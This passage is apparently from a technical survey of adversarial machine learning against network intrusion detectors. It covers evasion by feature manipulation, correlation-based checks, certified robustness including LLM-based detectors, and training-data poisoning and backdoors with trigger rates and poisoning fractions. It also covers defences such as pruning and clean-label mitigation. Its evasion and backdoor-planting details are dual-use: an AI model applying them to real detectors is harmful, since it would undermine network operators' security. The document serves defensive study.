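This calculation leaves out how far the score has to fall. Suppose malicious flows average 1 higher than benign ones in every feature, and the threshold is halfway between the two groups. The average malicious flow scores 0.5√d above the threshold. That distance grows as fast as the attacker's reach, so the attacker covers a fifth of it regardless of the number of features.

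Extra features help the attacker when they carry no information about the class. If only 4 of 81 equally weighted features separate the groups, the distance to the threshold is 0.22, and the attacker's 0.9 is four times what is needed. This is an extreme case, because training would normally give useless features smaller weights, but with limited data it rarely reduces those weights to zero.

Irrelevant features also weaken detectors that compare a flow with its neighbours, because they add random variation to the distances. If d features are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random flows averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With 4 features, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 5.7, so a flow that is 4 units out of place in one feature stands out, because it adds about 16. With 81 features,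 the average is 162 and the standard deviation is 25, so an extra 16 is within the ordinary variation. Analysts have a similar problem, since nobody can check 80 columns for every flow and notice one odd value.

### Values that rarely occur together

Additional features help the defender most when they are related. Suppose packet count and byte count have a correlation of 0.95 in benign flows, and a flow arrives with a packet count 1.5 standard deviations above average and a byte count 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual on its own, since about 13% of a normal distribution lies at least that far from the average, but the two hardly ever occur together.

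The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x holds the flow's values and μ the benign averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two features measured in standard deviations, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The flow in the example scores 8.775 / 0.0975 = 90. If benign values follow a normal distribution, 99% of benign flows score below 9.2, so this one fails. With uncorrelated features, it would have scored 4.5 and passed.

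A defender could instead test each feature separately, but the false alarms would accumulate. If each of 80 independent checks wrongly flags 1% of benign flows, 55% of benign flows (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) will trigger at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 1%, each check could flag only about one benign flow in 8,000. For a normal distribution, that means widening the permitted range from 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations on either side of the average, which lets an impersonator deviate further in every feature. Real features are often related, so their alarms would overlap and the total would usually be lower than 55%.

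A joint test such as the Mahalanobis distance has only one false-positive rate to control. Its alarm threshold rises with the number of features. With 80 features, the threshold is about 112 and an average benign flow scores 80. The mismatched packet and byte counts would still raise the score to about 168, but a single uncorrelated feature 4 standard deviations from its average would raise it only to about 95, which is below the threshold. A joint test over many features can therefore detect a broken correlation even when it misses a single unusual value.

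The test is harder to use on real flow records. With 80 features, the covariance matrix has 3,240 separate entries to estimate. If one feature is an exact sum of others, the matrix has no inverse, so the defender must first remove the redundancy. Many flow features are also far from normally distributed, so the defender has to set the limit from observed benign traffic. Like other correlation-based detectors, the test is better at catching edited records than altered packets, whose features tend to stay consistent with each other.

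### Attacks limited to a few features

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, expected the rules of network protocols to make intrusion detectors harder to attack than image classifiers. They extracted rules from the data, such as which services occur with which protocol, and designed an attack that obeyed them while changing as few features as possible. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against neural networks trained on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 when the attacker had full access to them. In one NSL-KDD run, the attack changed an average of about four features per record.

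A further experiment tested how many features an attacker needs to control. It let the attacker change only a random subset of NSL-KDD's 41 features and repeated the attack on 317 records with more than 55,000 different subsets. The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, but it was still just under 50% with five.

Under Li's controllability scheme, attackers can directly control 20 features in NSL-KDD, well above 12. The comparison is loose because the random sets included features that no attacker could set. The researchers also edited records without producing traffic or checking that the altered attacks still worked. But they chose the records that the network had classified most confidently, so the attack's success was not limited to borderline cases.

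Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this fragility partly to the small number of features and partly to skewed values, some of which occur almost entirely in benign traffic. This is compatible with the e√d calculation, in which more features help the attacker, because that calculation lets the attacker move every feature. An attacker who can move only k features, each by as much as M, can lower the equal-weight detector's score by Mk/√d, which shrinks as features are added. Moving four features by 3 lowers the score by 6 if the detector has 4 features and by only 1.3 if it has 81.

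Impersonation is usually closer to this second situation, because it can require large changes to the features an attacker controls. More features should then help the defender, provided that the detector bases its decision on many of them. The networks in this study evidently did not, since changing the same three features was sometimes enough to make a network misclassify more than 80% of the test records.

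The study also tested whether records altered to fool one network would fool a second network with the same design but trained on a different part of the data. The last column below averages the published results over 20 pairs of networks.

| Data | Inputs to the network | Success against the original network | Average success against another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 123 | 99–100% | 68% |
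| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 100% | 79% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 99–100% | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 94–99% | 1.5% |

Networks with more inputs were about as easy to fool directly, but attacks prepared on a substitute model transferred to them far less often. This could matter in intrusion detection, where an attacker seldom has the real model. The result is weak evidence about the number of features, though, because the image networks were of a different kind and the traffic signs had far more classes than the other data. A second attack, which applied one fixed set of changes to every record, transferred between the image networks somewhat more often.

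### Why removing features can backfire

Designers often drop features that add little accuracy, since a smaller model is less likely to fit quirks of its training data. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that dropping features can make evasion easier. (This is Bo Li, not the author of the controllability scheme.) They studied spam and online advertisements, where an attacker can often replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. If a filter checks for "money" but no longer checks for "cash", a spammer can write "cash" instead.

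The main experiment used four kinds of spam filter, trained on company e-mails with between 5 and 1,000 features. A simulated spammer could send a limited number of test messages and would give up if the changes needed became too large. Without the spammer, each filter's error stopped falling beyond a certain number of features. That number tended to be higher once the spammer responded. When a large share of the messages was malicious, evasion accounted for much of the error, and allowing substitutions could add to it.

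Network attackers can also substitute one behavior for another. For example, someone stealing a file can send it over several short connections instead of one long one. A detector that keeps the number of bytes in each flow but has dropped the number of recent connections would not record the switch.

Li and Vorobeychik tried two remedies. The first merged interchangeable features, so that "money" and "cash" counted as one feature. This often beat earlier defences on the company e-mails but did relatively poorly on another spam collection. The second chose the filter's weights by predicting how spammers would respond to them. It did best in all their tests, and it used more features when the simulated spammers could send more test messages.

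A spammer can change any word and can find out whether a message got through. Network attackers control only some features and rarely learn how the detector classified their traffic, so the spam results may not fully apply to them. The results also concern features dropped because they added little accuracy, so they are not direct evidence against the Perturb-ability Score, which drops features because they are easy to change. But a dropped feature might still have helped detect a substitution, so a defender should check which substitutions each removal makes harder to detect.

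### Columns and independent directions

Data with 80 columns may vary in far fewer than 80 independent ways. For example, a column that is always the sum of two others adds no information. The ambient dimension is the number of columns, and the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which real data vary. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) gives estimates for two image collections. Images in the first have 784 pixels and an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 38, depending on the method. Images in the second have 3,072 values and an intrinsic dimension of 9 to 32.

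Researchers have proved that the gap between the two dimensions affects how easily two-layer neural networks can be fooled, given certain assumptions about the data and training. A larger gap does not make the network worse on ordinary samples, but it lets a smaller change fool the network. If the attacker can move every column a little, the required change shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

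Real data hardly vary in some directions. The network's weights in those directions contribute almost the same amount for every sample in a group, so training does little to correct them. An attacker can use these weights to change the verdict by moving a sample in one of those directions. Haldar and colleagues call this an off-manifold attack, because the altered sample leaves the surface, or manifold, on which real data lie. An on-manifold attack keeps the sample on that surface and moves it towards samples that really belong to the other class.

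*It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey, describes work on neural networks in which attacks succeeded more often as the number of inputs grew, regardless of how the networks' layers were arranged. Training the networks to respond less sharply to small changes weakened the effect. Amsaleg and colleagues (2017), cited in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), also linked vulnerability to a higher intrinsic dimension. On that view, even features that add new information can help the attacker.

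In flow records, a gap between the dimensions helps the defender as well as the attacker. The flow with many packets and few bytes lay off the surface, so its Mahalanobis distance was very large. Checks on the relations between features can catch off-manifold attacks like this, and ordinary packets may be unable to produce them at all. A thorough impersonation stays on the surface, so it would not depend on the gap or trigger those checks.

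The gap may not be the main problem for flow detectors, since Zaro's attacks worked about as well when the eight identities ruled out some off-manifold directions. But eight identities capture only part of the dependence between 82 features. The theorem also does not apply to tree ensembles, which were the most robust in Zaro's tests.

### Guarantees for individual features

Attack experiments cannot rule out a better attack. A robustness certificate can, within limits, because it proves that no change below a certain size will alter the detector's verdict on a particular flow. The usual method, randomized smoothing, makes many noisy copies of the flow and takes a majority vote of the detector's verdicts. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning verdict has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

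R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is the certified radius, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, for example, the radius is 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41.

A single radius allows the same change in every direction, which makes sense for pixels but not for a mixture of durations, counts and flags. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapts the noise to each feature and gives each one its own radius, which is the furthest that feature can move within the certified region.

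*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended the region by also using how quickly the vote changes around the flow. In most classes, its average radius was at most 7.5% larger than that of BARS, though for one password-guessing attack it was 94% larger. An earlier method designed for images could certify nothing in many classes because it treated all traffic features alike.

For one denial-of-service attack, the radii for individual features ranged from about 0.04 for the variation in the time between packets to 11.4 for the size of the smallest packet the client sent. Huang and colleagues found that the detector was generally most sensitive to timing and much less sensitive to the lengths of the client's packets. This is a problem for the defender because senders have considerable control over their timing. Adding many features with large radii would not protect the timing feature with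 a radius of 0.04.

These radii also do not cover an attacker who moves every feature to its limit at once. If the certified region is an ellipsoid, an attacker who changes all d features by the same fraction of their radii stays inside it only if that fraction is at most 1/√d. With 80 features, that is about a ninth. The guarantee for many small changes is therefore much weaker than the separate radii suggest.

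*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) reduced this problem by certifying only the features an attacker can directly control. To cover an attacker who can move k features by up to e each, the certified radius must be at least e√k. For e = 0.05, the 25 controllable features in HIKARI-2021 require a radius of 0.25, while all 82 features would require 0.45. In Li's main tests, with σ = 0.25, a flow could reach a certified radius of 0.45 only if all 200 of its noisy copies were classified the same way.

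Li tested two language models on each of three datasets. The table gives the share of flows that the models classified correctly and certified against changes of 0.05 in every controllable feature.

| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.19 | 69% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.25 | 65% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.26 | 66% | 65% |

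The RT-IoT2022 results required extra training on noisy records. With the usual amount of this training, the shares were below 4%, so the number of controllable features was not the only obstacle.

To test whether it mattered which features received the noise, Li also compared the controllable features with random sets of the same size, this time at a fixed radius of 0.05. The models, trained with noise in every feature, correctly classified and certified an average of 70% of flows with the controllable features and 72% with the random ones. Choosing the controllable features therefore did not make certification easier overall, but it produced a certificate that covers changes an attacker can make. A certificate for a random set may cover changes to the server's replies and leave out changes to the client's packets.

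Even this guarantee is narrow. It leaves out indirectly controllable features. Li earlier counted 32 of these in HIKARI-2021, and covering them would raise the required radius from 0.25 to 0.38. The guarantee also assumes a change of only 0.05 per feature, which is tiny compared with the changes used in impersonation.

### Control matters more than the count

The number of features is a poor measure of risk because adding features can either increase the effect of many small changes or dilute the effect of a few large ones, and some features only repeat information from others. The share of features the attacker can control is a better measure, but each feature should be weighted by how much it affects the verdict. An attacker who controls a tenth of the features has a great advantage if the detector relies mainly on that tenth.

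Dependence between features helps the defender most when the attacker controls one feature but not the other. In the correlation example, an attacker who controls both packets and bytes can raise both to 1.5 standard deviations above average, which lowers the squared distance from 90 to 2.3 and lets the flow pass. If the byte count is stuck at 1.5 standard deviations below average, the attacker loses most of their freedom over the packet count, which must stay between about 2.2 and 0.6 standard deviations below average for the flow to pass.

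In real traffic, too, a combination of feature values might be unusual even when each value is common. For example, a server usually answers a failed login with a short refusal, however much data the client sends. A password guesser could make the requests as large as those of an ordinary session, but the replies would remain small.

Features that are easy to change can therefore be poor evidence on their own but still useful for checking against the others. A defender could base the main verdict on features that are hard to change and use the rest in a separate check of the relations between features. That would reduce the attacker's influence on the score while keeping the signs of a substitution. However, the separate check would add false alarms, and an attacker who knew which relations it tested could try to preserve them.

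## Whether benign-looking records can corrupt training

An attacker trying to evade a trained detector has to make the attack traffic fit the detector's existing summary of normal traffic. An attacker who can influence the training data may be able to change that summary instead. Poisoned records usually have to look benign, because a record that the operator or the current detector recognises as hostile is unlikely to enter the training data as an example of normal behaviour.

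### Three kinds of damage

In an anomaly detector, the damage is usually drift. The range of traffic the detector treats as normal shifts a little with each update, until it includes an attack that once fell outside it.

In a supervised detector, poisoned records can shift the boundary between the two classes. The detector then misses more attacks, including some unrelated to the person who poisoned it.

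A backdoor changes much less, because it affects only flows that carry the attacker's chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Operators are less likely to notice a backdoor than a shifted boundary or drift, because a backdoor has little effect on accuracy or the number of false alarms. A shifted boundary lowers accuracy, which operators can measure on records they trust. Drift tends to push some benign traffic outside what the model now treats as normal, so false alarms may rise.

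### How an outsider could reach the training data

In *SoK*, a review of 98 publications, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) object that developers usually build intrusion detectors in secure environments with thoroughly checked traffic, so outsiders seldom get a chance to interfere. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise judged it mostly unrealistic for attackers to have access to the training data.

The objection is weaker when the operator retrains on live traffic. Pan Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, accept that organisations guard their training data closely, but point out that detectors need regular updates as networks change. (Pan Li is not one of the two Lis cited earlier.) An attacker who can send traffic into the network may get some of it into the next update without touching a stored file. elShehaby and Matrawy found that daily retraining weakened evasion attacks based on day-old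 knowledge of the model, but it would also give a poisoner a new opportunity every day.

Shared data also gives attackers a way to corrupt training. Vitorino and colleagues themselves make an exception for organisations that rely heavily on third-party datasets or outsource their security. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) add that security datasets often come from crowdsourced feeds. In federated learning, several organisations or devices train one model together, and an attacker may control one of them.

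An attacker who gets a record into the training data usually doesn't control its label, because someone else assigns it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a malware author who plants a sample in a detector's training set but must leave the labeling to the engineers. Earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled the labels too. Suciu and colleagues propose describing attackers by their knowledge of the features, their knowledge of the learning algorithm, the training examples they have, and the features they can change.

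Researchers call a poisoning attack "clean-label" if the attacker does not change any labels. This kind of poisoning is the closest to feature impersonation, because the planted records must look benign enough to be labelled benign. It generally takes more poisoned records than an attack in which the attacker can also falsify labels.

### How far accepted traffic can move "normal"

Researchers studied drift first. In 2006, Nelson and Joseph analysed it for a detector that averages all its past data. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned detectors based on principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most. They proposed the "boil frog" attack, which Li and colleagues liken to their own method because both work gradually over many updates.

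Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much such an attacker can achieve. Their detector averages its training records to get a centre and raises an alert when a new record lies farther from that centre than a fixed radius. Every record it accepts becomes training data. They assumed a strong attacker who knows the algorithm and the current centre exactly.

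Suppose the detector starts with n clean records. An accepted record lies at most one radius from the centre, so the first one can move the average by at most 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second can move it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i accepted records, the centre has moved by at most

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n) radii.

To move the average of n clean records by one radius, the attacker must add enough records, i, for ln(1 + i/n) to reach 1. This requires at least n(e − 1) records, or about 1.72n. With 10,000 clean records, that is 17,183. Each further radius takes more records than the last, because each new record has less weight in the average as the total grows.

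Nelson and Joseph found it reassuring that the attacker's effort grows exponentially. Kloft and Laskov were less reassured, because a detector that never discards old records cannot adapt to a changing network. If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of records, n, and discards one for each that arrives, every accepted record can move the centre by 1/n of a radius, so i records can move it by i/n radii. The table shows the results of both formulas for a detector with 10,000 records.

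| Distance the centre must move | Records needed if the detector keeps everything | Records needed if it keeps a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 1,972 | 1,800 |
| 1 radius | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 2 radii | 63,891 | 20,000 |
| 3 radii | 190,855 | 30,000 |

The first row matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of web exploit against a detector trained on real web requests, and the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Keeping all past data makes almost no difference over such short distances. Keeping past data protects mainly against attacks that look nothing like normal traffic, which are already the easiest to catch.

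Changing which record is discarded did not help much either. Kloft and Laskov tried discarding the stored record most similar to the new one, which keeps the collection varied. In simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. On real web requests, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the 250 training records before an exploit passed.

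All of these figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new traffic. When benign records keep arriving, they pull the centre back, and the pull grows with the distance. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic and the centre has moved D radii, the forward push is proportional to ν and the backward pull to (1 − ν)D. They balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

On average, the centre never moves beyond that point, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move it by 0.053 radii. To hide the 20 exploits, an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation with the exploit that needed the most, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, as the formula predicts.

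The limit depends on the operator monitoring false positives. As the centre moves, some benign records fall outside the boundary and the detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore advise operators to collect new data for a while, perhaps a day, and estimate the false-positive rate before updating. If the rate is too high, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. With a false-positive cut-off of 0.5%, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.058 radii on average, barely more than before.

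This is the best protection against drift that anyone has both proved and tested, but it covers a very simple detector that starts from clean data. It also protects busy networks better than quiet ones. Supplying 5% of the requests to a popular website would be expensive and conspicuous, but on a server that receives 200 requests a day, an attacker would need to send only ten a day.

### Attacks that nobody noticed in the training data

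Drift can occur even without a clever attacker, because an intrusion may already be under way when the operator records the traffic meant to define normal behaviour. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by training six neural anomaly detectors on benign traffic mixed with up to 12% attack traffic. They repeated each test 20 times.

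On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, every detector got worse. The best, DUAD, fell from an F1 score of 67.5% with clean data to 43.7% with 12% contamination, and NeuTraLAD fell from 61.7% to 24.8%. The weakest detector's F1 hardly changed, but it started at only 33%.

In a smaller but more worrying test, the researchers contaminated benign training data with botnet traffic alone, at a ratio of 1%, and an autoencoder then missed every botnet attack. Nkashama and colleagues describe this as a backdoor scenario, but the attacks needed no trigger. It seems closer to drift, since the detector had learned to treat botnet traffic as normal. The botnet records weren't disguised, and they corrupted the training because nobody removed them from the data.

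DUAD partly counters contamination by repeatedly clustering its training records and keeping only those that seem normal. On the older NSL-KDD data, this kept its F1 score above 91% at every level of contamination. It worked much less well on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where many attacks overlap with benign traffic. Such cleaning is therefore least dependable against records that resemble benign ones, which an impersonator would supply.

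### A boundary that moves with each retraining

Li and colleagues tested the supervised version of gradual poisoning. Before each retraining, their attacker adds records that the current model classifies as normal but that lie near the attacks. Each retraining then moves the boundary further into the attack side. The table shows accuracy on Kyoto 2006+, a dataset collected from real servers and decoys at Kyoto University.

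| Retraining rounds | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 64.8% | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| 15 | 57.0% | 54.2% | 53.8% |

The final figures are little better than guessing, but this attacker had very favorable conditions. Li and colleagues set the ratio of poisoned to existing training data at 7%. If every round added poisoned records at that ratio, they would make up 29% of the data after five rounds and 64% after fifteen. Kloft and Laskov's attacker could not have supplied that large a share of a busy network's traffic.

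The attack also requires the planted records to be labeled benign in the next training set. That would happen if the operator trusted the current detector's labels, but perhaps not if an analyst checked them. Li and colleagues say their attacker knows only the training data, but their method also uses the target model's classifications. An operator who tested each new model on a fixed set of trusted records would see accuracy fall long before round 15.

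### Backdoors in flow records

A backdoor would pass that test. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could plant one by adding traffic, without changing or removing anyone else's traffic or controlling the labels. The detectors were neural networks and boosted decision trees, some trained on statistics covering all of a machine's connections to a given port within 30 seconds.

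In image recognition, a small bright square can be the trigger, but a network attacker needs real connections that together produce the desired statistics. Severi and colleagues report that their backdoors worked with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned. They also found ways to make the poisoned records blend in with the rest of the data.

This is the most direct evidence that traffic correctly labeled benign can still plant a backdoor. But the attacker in the experiments had the advantage of receiving 15% of the test data as a sample, and so knew traffic very similar to the victim's. In the main scenario the attacker could also query the detector, although Severi and colleagues tried versions that did not need queries.

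Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues report much lower thresholds in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (October 2026). They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on 80% of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data. They poisoned training records so that botnet, password-guessing and denial-of-service attacks would pass as benign when the trigger was present. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 0.97, so the usual tests did not reveal the poisoning.

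Their headline result is that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough for a highly effective backdoor. The detailed figures for password guessing are less dramatic at that level:

| Training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Success rate after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

At a poisoning level of 0.001%, the backdoor failed nearly three times out of four, but it became fully reliable at 0.005%. The headline fits some of the other results better, since poisoning one pair of features together gave success rates near 100% at the lowest levels tested. Timing features were generally stronger triggers than packet rates.

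The full dataset has about 16.2 million flows. If Spelter and colleagues used nearly all of them, 0.001% of the training data would be about 130 flows and 0.005% would be about 650, few enough for an attacker to send easily.

It is unclear whether sent traffic would have the same effect. Spelter and colleagues changed values in stored records without producing packets, and they do not specify whether the attacker sets the labels. One of their strongest triggers was the total time between the server's packets, which a client cannot directly control. The results therefore apply best to someone who can tamper with a dataset, and Severi and colleagues' higher figure of 0.1% is a better guide to what an outsider might need.

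### Finding a backdoor and removing it

Spelter and colleagues also designed a defence for a network that has already been trained. It first looks for the trigger. For each feature, it takes records that the network does not classify as benign, changes only that feature, and counts how many the network then classifies as benign. It changes the feature in three ways: adding a fixed amount, substituting a fixed value, or drawing a value at random from the benign class. The third is feature impersonation on a small scale, used here as a diagnostic test.

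The test records the smallest change that makes enough of the records pass, for example 80%, along with the success rate. These measurements are not enough to identify a trigger, because unpoisoned networks are also very sensitive to some features. In one poisoned network, the real trigger ranked only 21st when the researchers sorted features by the size of the change required.

The defence therefore needs a comparison. The operator trains a second network of the same design to imitate normal behaviour, using a small set of trusted data. This process is called distillation. The operator then runs the same tests on both networks. For each feature, let a be the difference between the two smallest changes and b the difference between the two highest success rates, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. The suspicion score is

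(a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3.

When the trigger was the flow's duration, that feature had the largest difference in required change, so a was 1. The success rates differed by 0.1625, against a maximum of 0.185, so b was 0.88. Duration scored 1.07, and the next-highest feature scored 0.67.

The right feature ranked first in two of the three reported cases. In the third it ranked second, with 0.889 against 0.914 for a packet-rate feature. Both features depend on how fast the server replies, so the confusion is understandable, but an operator who acted only on the top result would have investigated the wrong one. In all three cases the trigger was in a single feature. A trigger spread over several might be harder to find by changing one feature at a time.

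Poisoning made the network easier to fool, but the comparison also suggests that it may not have been very hard to fool before. In the duration example, the highest attack success rates against the two networks differed by only 16 percentage points. If the poisoned network was fooled nearly every time, some change to the same feature fooled the trusted one more than 80% of the time.

Once operators know the trigger, they can clean the data or repair the network. To clean the data, they remove or correct the training records that contain the trigger and retrain the network, which requires access to the original records. Spelter and colleagues give no figures for data cleaning.

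They do give figures for the repair, called pruning. The operator compares how the network's neurons respond with and without the trigger, then disables the most suspicious ones until the backdoor mostly stops working. Brief training on new, clean data then restores lost accuracy.

Pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels. At the other level, 0.005%, 26% of attacks still succeeded. This was the lowest level at which the backdoor had worked every time before pruning, but Spelter and colleagues do not explain why it was the hardest to repair. The table reports one figure per level without a measure of variation, so the exception could be due to chance. An operator should therefore test a network again after pruning it. Pruning does not apply to tree ensembles, because they have no neurons.

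Obtaining trusted data may be the largest obstacle. Severi and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that experts have to examine security data by hand to make sure nobody has tampered with it, which costs much more than checking photographs. They tried Selective Amnesia, an existing defence that makes a neural network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on clean data, on a botnet detector. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, the defence failed to stop the backdoor. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not eliminate the attack.

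Severi and colleagues' own defence needs no trusted data. They reason that a clean-label attacker can only poison benign records, and that an effective trigger must use features that are important to the model. The defence groups the benign training records by those features, then scores the groups repeatedly to isolate the suspicious ones. It reduced attack success by up to 90%, even with as much as 5% of the data poisoned, and kept false positives low. It works on boosted trees as well as neural networks. Its weakness is that benign traffic varies, so an unusual but legitimate group of records can also look suspicious.

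Some defenses offer mathematical guarantees, but only against a few poisoned records. One, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data among many models that vote, so each poisoned record can influence only one of them. With 250 models trained on a standard set of photographs, it could guarantee half of the verdicts against up to nine added or deleted records. Severi and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for security because they reduce the detector's performance too much.

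A detector that learns continuously needs a defence that can judge new data as it arrives. *Mitigating Data Deficiencies and Poisoning in Network-Centric Cybersecurity Systems*, an Auburn University thesis, describes a defence that calculates the smallest feasible change that would reverse the model's classification of each new record. In clean data, these values stay fairly stable from one batch to the next. If a batch looks only mildly unusual, the defence filters out the odd records. If the whole batch looks wrong, the defence compares it with earlier clean batches instead. It outperformed two existing defences on three simulated kinds of poisoning. Slow drift would be a harder test, because the earlier batches might already contain some of the attacker's records.

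### When several networks train one model

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own traffic and sends the result to a server, which combines the copies. The raw data stays private, so the server cannot inspect it for poison.

In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues poisoned the data of one participant out of ten. They conclude that altering an influential feature deceives the server without noticeably reducing accuracy and that flipping labels is easy to detect, but their results do not support this well.

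In the label-flipping tests, accuracy is 4% when the attacker flips 1% of one participant's labels, 97% at 3% and 3% at 10%. Flipping more labels should not restore accuracy. The clean model's accuracy was 96.8% and the lowest figure was 3.2%, which add up to 100%. These results would occur if the model gave every record the same label and that label sometimes changed between runs.

The success rates don't help either. For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues measured success as accuracy on test data with all the labels reversed, so the success rate is always close to 100% minus the ordinary accuracy. For altered features, success is almost identical to accuracy, for example 96.3% and 96.4%. If they again used accuracy as the measure of success, this time on altered records, a high figure would mean the model resisted the attack. They also report that training the server on random subsets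 of features defeats the altered-feature attack, but that result relies on the same measure.

Nowroozi and colleagues mention a more relevant attack by Nguyen and colleagues, who used compromised household devices to add small amounts of malicious data to a shared detector's training without being noticed. Spelter and colleagues report that other researchers have developed defences that reject unusual contributions from participants. But participants' networks can differ greatly for innocent reasons, so a server that rejects everything unusual might exclude an honest hospital or factory.

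### Models that learn from examples on the spot

Developers train tabular foundation models in advance on large numbers of tables. The user then supplies some labelled records, called the context, which the model uses to classify new records without ordinary retraining. Anyone who can influence the context can therefore affect how the model classifies those new records.

In November 2026, Nassiri et al. tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with contexts of 2,000 records. One of their attacks most directly tests whether benign-looking data can do harm, because the attacker could not alter any record or label and could only choose which genuine records to include. The attacker chose the records most similar to the opposite class, up to 20% of the context.

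It had no systematic effect. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.6% and TabICL's from 99.8% to 99.7%. Nor did the models get steadily worse on the most difficult test records. Nassiri et al. caution that they tested only one way of choosing records and that others might work. Both models were also almost perfect on these datasets, which left little confusion for an attacker to exploit.

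By contrast, when just 10 of the 2,000 records were given a trigger and a false benign label, TabPFN-2.5 missed 96% of the malicious CIC-IDS2017 flows that carried the trigger, and TabICL missed more than 99%. Accuracy on ordinary flows remained above 99%. False labels without a trigger did less damage. With 20% of the context mislabeled, TabPFN-2.5 still reached 98.9% accuracy, while TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2%.

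The main trigger consisted of values far outside the usual range, so a simple range check might have caught it. The attacker also had to falsify labels, which few outsiders can do. XGBoost, tested for comparison, let none of the triggered flows through, but it was trained on clean data, so this result does not show that tree ensembles resist poisoning. Nassiri et al. recommend that users check where the context records came from and whether their labels are correct.

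## Whether the checks hold against attackers who expect them

Researchers have mostly tested feature-integrity checks with attacks designed to fool the intrusion detector but not the check itself. A high detection rate in these tests therefore shows how well the check works against attackers who don't know about it.

Attackers may soon learn how a detector works. Wagner and Soto argued in 2002 that the code of any popular detector would leak, and researchers now often publish theirs. *IDSMorph*, for instance, released its source code, trained models and settings. An operator can still keep some details secret, such as the random byte spacing that Fogla and colleagues proposed, and can replace a leaked setting far more easily than a leaked design.

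Tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the checks have some value, since many intruders never study the defences they face, but the results are a best case for the defence. Bunzel and Siwakoti warn in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an attacker who knew about their timing checks might do better than the one they tested, who did not.

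### What a fair test needs

A fair test evaluates the detector and the check as one system. Bunzel and Siwakoti describe a setup that treats traffic as benign only if both the detector and the check accept it, so an attack has to pass both.

In an invented example, an attacker who ignores the check gets 60 of 100 malicious flows past the detector. The check catches 57 of those, so it seems to stop 95% of evasions. A second attacker tries to evade both the detector and the check. This is harder, so only 40 of 100 flows pass the detector, but the check catches just 4 of them and 36 get through. The check still helps, since 60 flows would have got through without it, but it helps far less than it appeared to against the first attacker.

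An attack planned around a defence can still be weak. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested looked secure until the researchers improved their search. If a defence survives one informed attacker, a better-informed or more persistent one may still beat it.

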